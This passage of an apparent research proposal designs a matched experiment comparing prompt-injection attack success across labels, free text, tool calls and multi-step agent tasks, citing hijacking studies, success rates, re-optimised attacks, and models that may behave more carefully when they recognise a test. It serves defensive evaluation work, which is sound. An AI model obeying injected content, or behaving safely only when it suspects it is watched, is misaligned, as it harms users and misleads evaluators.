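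| Multi-step task | A search, a comparison of several pages and an order | The order record shows the kettle |

The model writes its reasons before the label because reasons written afterward can't affect its decision. A real experiment would need a few hundred such decisions, about job applicants, invoices and security alerts as well as products.

Chouldechova and colleagues define what an attack success rate (ASR) measures by the criterion for success, the range of goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. This design can hold all three fixed.

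Choosing between two tool calls is much like choosing between two labels, so comparing those formats shows the effect of making the output an action. Comparing labels with free text shows the effect of removing the fixed list of options, and comparing one tool call with the multi-step task shows the effect of adding steps.

Other things can easily change along with the format. In *ToolHazard*, attack success depended on whether tools returned free text or structured data, so the product page has to reach the model in the same form every time. The prompt should list the tools even when the model only has to write a label, and the system prompt should stay the same apart from the sentence that specifies the output. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a few sentences urging either caution or more tool use, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending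 on the model, so a careless change of wording could outweigh any effect of the format.

### Carried-over and re-optimised attacks

Researchers would test each attack in two ways. They would first develop it on labels and reuse the same text in the other four formats to measure transfer. They would then develop a new version for each format, with the same number of queries to the model, to measure vulnerability to an attacker who knows the format.

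Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time on a labelling task, 15% when the same text is used against an agent, and 45% once the text is re-optimised for the agent. The original text was specific to the labelling task, but the agent is almost as easy to attack. A test that used only the original text would report a third of the success rate that the re-optimised attack achieves.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) includes a test of the first kind, in which researchers tried attacks written for an email assistant unchanged on a coding agent with a different system prompt, context and tools. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time. The coding agent could also send email, so the test changed the agent's job more than the action the attacker wanted.

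NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much re-optimising attacks can raise their success rate. On an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of AgentDojo cases, while the strongest attack developed for that model succeeded in 81%. The red team developed its attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so the increase was not just a result of fitting attacks to the test cases. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. The red team adapted its attacks to a new model, not to a new kind of output, but testing an agent only with attacks carried over from another setting could understate its vulnerability in the same way.

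The matched experiment also needs separate decisions for developing and testing attacks. Researchers could use a third of the decisions for development and the rest for testing. Keeping one whole subject, such as invoices, out of development would show whether the attacks also work on an unfamiliar subject.

NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that transfer between models can work in only one direction. The same might be true between formats, so researchers should also test attacks made for agents on labeling tasks. Five formats give 25 combinations of attack and test format, including 20 in which the attack is tested on a format other than the one it was made for.

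### Controls and graders

Every format needs three controls. Runs with no attack show how often the model recommends the kettle by mistake. Runs with a harmless insertion of equal length, such as a passage about delivery times, show whether extra text alone causes errors. In the third, the user openly asks for the attacker's outcome, here an order for the kettle. If the agent still fails 30% of the time, most of its failures to complete an attack may come from inability to do the task.

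*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws on a method with two further checks. A null test compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. A positive control is a change with a known effect, which the test should detect. Researchers could run the no-attack condition twice as a null test and include an old model that a simple attack is known to defeat as a positive control.

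The grader needs its own control, because a rule that detects unsafe actions may also flag harmless ones. The rules used by Gupta and colleagues flagged 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs with tools, depending on the model. False positives at that level would have little effect on a measured unsafe-call rate of 52%, but they could account for much of a measured rate of 3%.

Researchers should apply one common grader to all five formats, in addition to each format's usual grader, to check whether the output endorses the kettle. People would label a sample of outputs from each format so that the researchers could correct the common grader's errors separately for each one.

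*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) supports using more than one grader. It compared a benchmark's own scoring, LLM judges, and checks on the agent's commitments across 2,160 runs of customer-service agents, and concluded that a widely used evaluator can miss a serious type of failure. Its strongest judge's verdicts also changed with the information in the prompt. If a judge sees a full action log for agents but only the final text for summaries, its verdicts on the two are therefore not directly comparable.

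Researchers should run every combination at least three times. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages, explains that with only one run per combination, a real interaction between all the factors can't be distinguished from random noise. Repeated runs also show what a persistent attacker could achieve. In NIST's AgentDojo tests, the average success rate across five injected tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

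### The regression

A logistic regression can then separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the format. For two formats, labels and agents, it is

log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*A* + β₂*F* + β₃(*A* × *F*) + *u* + *v* + *w*.

Here *p* is the probability of the attacker's outcome, and the left side is its log-odds. *A* is 1 if there is an attack and 0 if not, and *F* is 1 for an agent and 0 for a label. The terms mean the following:

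- β₀ is the log-odds of the attacker's outcome on labels with no attack, which reflects ordinary mistakes.
- β₁ is the amount by which an attack raises the log-odds on labels.
- β₂ is the difference between agents and labels when there is no attack.
- β₃, the interaction, is how much more or less an attack adds on agents than on labels.
- *u*, *v* and *w* are random effects for the item (the decision), the model and the attack text. They allow some decisions to be harder, some models weaker and some attacks stronger than others. *w* applies only to runs with an attack.

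With all five formats, β₂ and β₃ each become four coefficients, one for each format other than labels. The harmless insertion gets its own term so the regression doesn't mix it with the clean runs.

Random effects treat the items as a sample from a larger set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, and recommends this kind of regression as one way to estimate the second. The second is the relevant one here because the findings should apply beyond the particular items tested.

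The regression should also let the random effects for model and attack differ by format. Gupta and colleagues tested harmful requests with and without jailbreak-style pressure. Among requests refused in chat, pressure raised the share that led to an unsafe tool call from 52% to 66% on Qwen3-14B, made no difference on Llama-3.1-70B, and coincided with a small fall on Gemma-3-27B. If models differ this much in their response to a change of format, thousands of runs on four models are still a sample of only four for drawing conclusions about models in general. A regression that omits this variation would greatly understate the uncertainty in β₃.

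*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a Bayesian version for small data sets, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It pulls extreme estimates from small groups towards the overall average. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used it on real agent tests and found an interaction of the same form as β₃, in which more random word choice lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

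Leaving out the item term wastes the main advantage of matched documents. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on the same 1,497 questions. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for question reduced it to 0.0130, about the same reduction that 45% more questions would have given.

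The regression can also mislead, because an effect that is larger in log-odds can be smaller in percentage points. Suppose an attack raises the rate of bad outcomes from 10% to 50% on labels and from 2% to 20% on agents. In percentage points, the increase is much smaller on agents (18 against 40). But the attack multiplies the odds by 12.25 on agents and by only 9 on labels, so β₃ is positive, which suggests that agents are more vulnerable. Researchers should therefore use the regression to estimate the rates of bad outcomes, then compare the increases in percentage points, which are closer to what a developer needs to know.

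### Does the order of the attacks carry over?

Two formats can have the same average success rate while different attacks succeed on each. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests on security logs, attacks had the same average success rate on labels and recommendations, but false claims of authority worked better on labels and imitated formatting worked better on recommendations.

Researchers would rank the attacks by success rate in each format and calculate the rank correlation between the two orders, once for the unchanged texts and once for the re-optimised versions. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

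The experiment needs many more attacks than most studies use. Two unrelated rankings of four attacks match perfectly one time in 24, so even perfect agreement is weak evidence. With 12 attacks and a measured correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. With 30 attacks, it narrows to about 0.45 to 0.85.

Noise also lowers the correlation between formats, since two runs of the same test would not rank the attacks identically. Researchers can estimate the noise by splitting the runs in one format into halves and correlating the halves. If the halves correlate at only 0.8, a correlation of 0.7 between formats is close to the highest they could expect.

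The same calculation can be applied to models. Gong and colleagues found that models ranked differently depending on whether attacks sought incorrect or harmful answers, so changing the format might also change their ranking.

### What each result would mean

Researchers should decide how to interpret the results before they collect any. They could base their rules on two measurements of the re-optimised attacks. The first is an attack's effect on agents minus its effect on labels, in percentage points, where each effect is the rate with the attack minus the rate without it in that format. The second is the rank correlation between the attacks' results on labels and their results on agents.

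| Conclusion about label results | 95% interval for the difference | 95% interval for the rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| They predict agent results | Entirely between −10 and +10 | Entirely above 0.5 |
| They overstate the danger | Entirely below −10 | Entirely above 0.5 |
| They understate the danger | Entirely above +10 | Entirely above 0.5 |
| They are unrelated, or too weakly related to be useful | Any | Entirely below 0.5 |
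| Undecided | Any other combination | Any other combination |

Label results that overstate or understate the danger are still useful if attacks rank in the same order on labels as on the agent. A developer could test many attacks on labels with little effort and run only the strongest on the agent. If the rankings differ, similar averages are a coincidence, and the developer has to test the agent directly.

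To meet the condition in the first row, researchers have to show that any difference is too small to matter. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment would rarely find one even if agents were much more vulnerable. The ten-point margin is a matter of judgement. It would be too wide for a system that moves money, but reducing it to two points would take about 25 times as many runs.

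The same rules could compare labels with each of the other formats, but making four comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, six uncorrected tests among four equally good models produced at least one false difference 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies standard corrections to every comparison, including the ones a researcher might prefer not to report.

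### How many runs?

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the effect. To detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding a real effect) at the 5% significance level, each of two independent groups needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *m* is the average of *p*₁ and *p*₂. Suppose an agent normally completes 80% of its users' tasks. If an attack cuts this to 30%, the formula gives 14.3, so 15 runs per group are enough. If the attack cuts it only to 75%, each group needs about 1,100 runs. A test big enough to detect hijacks could therefore easily miss an attack that makes the agent slightly worse.

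Comparing an attack's effects in two formats takes more runs than measuring its effect in one, because it requires estimating four rates instead of two. Suppose an attack raises the rate of bad outcomes by 40 points on labels (from 10% to 50%) and by 30 points on agents (from 2% to 32%). Detecting that ten-point difference takes about 450 independent runs in each of the four groups. If the two effects are equal, showing that they differ by less than ten points takes about 630 runs per group.

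Pairing reduces these numbers. In a paired test, researchers run the same document with and without the attack and analyse the change for each document. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, this removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. The variance of a difference between two averages becomes

(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) ÷ *n*.

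Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 75% one takes about 1,100 documents per group if the groups use different documents. If both groups use the same documents, and the results with and without the attack have a correlation of 0.5, about 550 are enough. The agent then succeeds without the attack but fails with it on about 11% of documents, and does the opposite on about 6%, so the test compares these two shares. With a correlation of 0.8, about 220 documents are enough. Using the same documents doesn't reduce the number needed if the results are uncorrelated.

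Repeating each run also helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. By his formula, the limit would be about 6.6 points even with unlimited answers, because the result would still depend on which questions were chosen.

Researchers also can't count related runs as independent. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias a model's judgements, had 8,387 observations but an effective sample size of only 870, because each item had many results and these were slightly correlated (0.066).

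Agents bring another source of variation, which more tasks can't remove. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps track of its work. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 agent benchmarks and measured how reliably they rank models:

reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S*/*k* + *R*/*nk*).

*M* is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. *T* and *S* are the variances due to some models suiting particular tasks or scaffolds, respectively, and *R* is the remaining noise. The number of tasks is *n*, and the number of scaffolds is *k*. Adding tasks shrinks the terms containing *T* and *R* but does not change *S*/*k*. If *S* equals *M* and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%, however many tasks are added.

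In Hardy and colleagues' data, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by less than 0.1. These benchmarks measure ability, not resistance to attack, but the same problem applies here. The matched experiment should use at least three scaffolds, because with only one, nobody could tell whether a difference between labels and agents came from the extra steps or from the scaffold.

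### What existing studies supply

Several studies already contain parts of this design.

| Study | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | The same harmful request in chat and with tools | Injections, long tasks, identical wording |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Every combination of scenario, wording and system prompt, run three times | Injections in outside data |
| Cui and colleagues | Every combination of target task, injected task and attack wording | The same content in different formats |
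| Pandey and Bhujang | The same documents for labels, summaries and recommendations | Tool use and long tasks |
| Hofer and colleagues | State checks, with carried-over and optimised attacks | A label or free-text version |
| Gong and colleagues | Identical attacks for every model, excluding errors also seen without an attack | The same decision in every format |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Harmless tasks with known answers, and a check on the effect of rewording | Injections and agents |

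Two details in Cartagena and Teixeira's design would be especially useful. They wrote each request two ways, one naming the tools and one describing only the goal, which shows whether naming a tool prompts the model to use it. They also included legitimate requests for permitted data to check for false alarms.

The quickest start would be to extend the work on security logs, which already uses the same documents for labels, summaries and recommendations. A tool that closes or escalates an alert would add the fourth format. The multi-step task would take the most work, because researchers would have to build a simulated company in which the agent finds the logs, investigates and acts.

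### Would the result hold in real use?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes external validity as whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes. It advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. The matched experiment tests external validity across outcomes only, so it would not show that simulated shops resemble real ones.

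Whether a score is right also depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on how much text an agent may process. A score obtained under a tight limit is right for the agent with that limit, but it may not apply to an agent with a larger one, and it is wrong as a measure of the model's ability. *Log analysis* also warns that minor changes to prompts, scaffolds or budgets can reverse a result, which is another reason to use several scaffolds.

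Choosing realistic inputs is harder for open-ended systems than for classifiers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that researchers must say which population or process their test represents and why it suits the intended use. A user's next message depends on the model's last reply and the application's design, so a random sample of past conversations may not represent future ones. Attackers make this problem worse because they choose their inputs to cause failures.

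Work on ordinary agent benchmarks suggests that results carry over unevenly from one benchmark to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis in which rank correlations between six benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A correlation near the top of that range would satisfy the rule for predicting agent results if the experiment used enough attacks, but one near the bottom would not. The benchmarks differed in subject as well as format, so the matched experiment should produce higher correlations if format has little effect.

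### Cost, stand-ins, test awareness and ageing

Cost is the most obvious objection. The experiment needs 90,000 runs to test 300 decisions in five formats, under five conditions (no attack, harmless insertion, open request, carried-over attack and re-optimised attack), on four models, with three repeats. That excludes extra scaffolds and the queries used to develop attacks. Multi-step tasks account for 18,000 of the runs and would cost $18,000 at $1 each. But Luettgau and colleagues note that one task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. At $200 each, the multi-step tasks would cost $3.6 million.

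Short simulated tasks would keep the cost near the lower figure, and existing studies have included tens of thousands of runs. A smaller first experiment could use only labels and the multi-step task. If their results matched closely, testing the three formats in between would be less urgent, although opposite effects could still cancel out. If the results differed, testing the other formats would show where the difference arises.

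A second objection is that researchers often use harmless stand-ins for harmful tasks, and models respond to the two differently. Cui and colleagues' attacks succeeded far more often when the injected task was permitted than when it was forbidden. Success rates on stand-ins therefore can't be taken as success rates on harmful tasks.

Stand-ins may distort the comparison between settings less. With simple attack wording on Llama 3, attacks succeeded 2.1 times as often on real applications as on classic tasks when the injected task was permitted, and 1.9 times as often when it was forbidden. The ratios were 1.3 and 1.4 on Mixtral, and 2.3 and 3.0 on GPT-4o-mini. The gap in percentage points was much larger for permitted tasks on all three models. Stand-ins might therefore give a fair estimate of the ratio between settings but not of the percentage-point difference, on which the decision rules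 depend. The experiment should include some harmful tasks in a sealed simulation to check this. Stand-ins are less of a problem for attacks on kettle advice, where the real attack is a mild request.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave more carefully, and this could easily happen more in some formats than in others. A request to label a review looks much the same in a test and in real use, while a simulated shop with six products and invented brands may look artificial. Agents would then seem safer than they are, and label results would appear to overstate the danger. If the effect were equal in every format, it would lower all the rates but might leave the comparison roughly intact.

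Researchers could vary how realistic the simulated shops are and see whether the attack success rate rises with realism. They could also search the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion, although suspicion may not appear there. Neither check is conclusive. A stronger test would compare the simulation with a copy of a real system that contains real records with the private details removed.

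Finally, the success rates from the matched experiment could be out of date within months. NIST found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor but was still highly vulnerable to new ones.

The difference in attack success rates between labelling tasks and agent tasks might stay stable even as the rates themselves change from model to model, but this is only a guess. Researchers could test it by including two or three generations of the same model family in the experiment. They could also publish the code and most of the documents, keep the remaining documents private so that developers can't train on them, and repeat the experiment on each major new model. Each repeat would need newly optimised attacks, because old ones would make almost any new model look safe.
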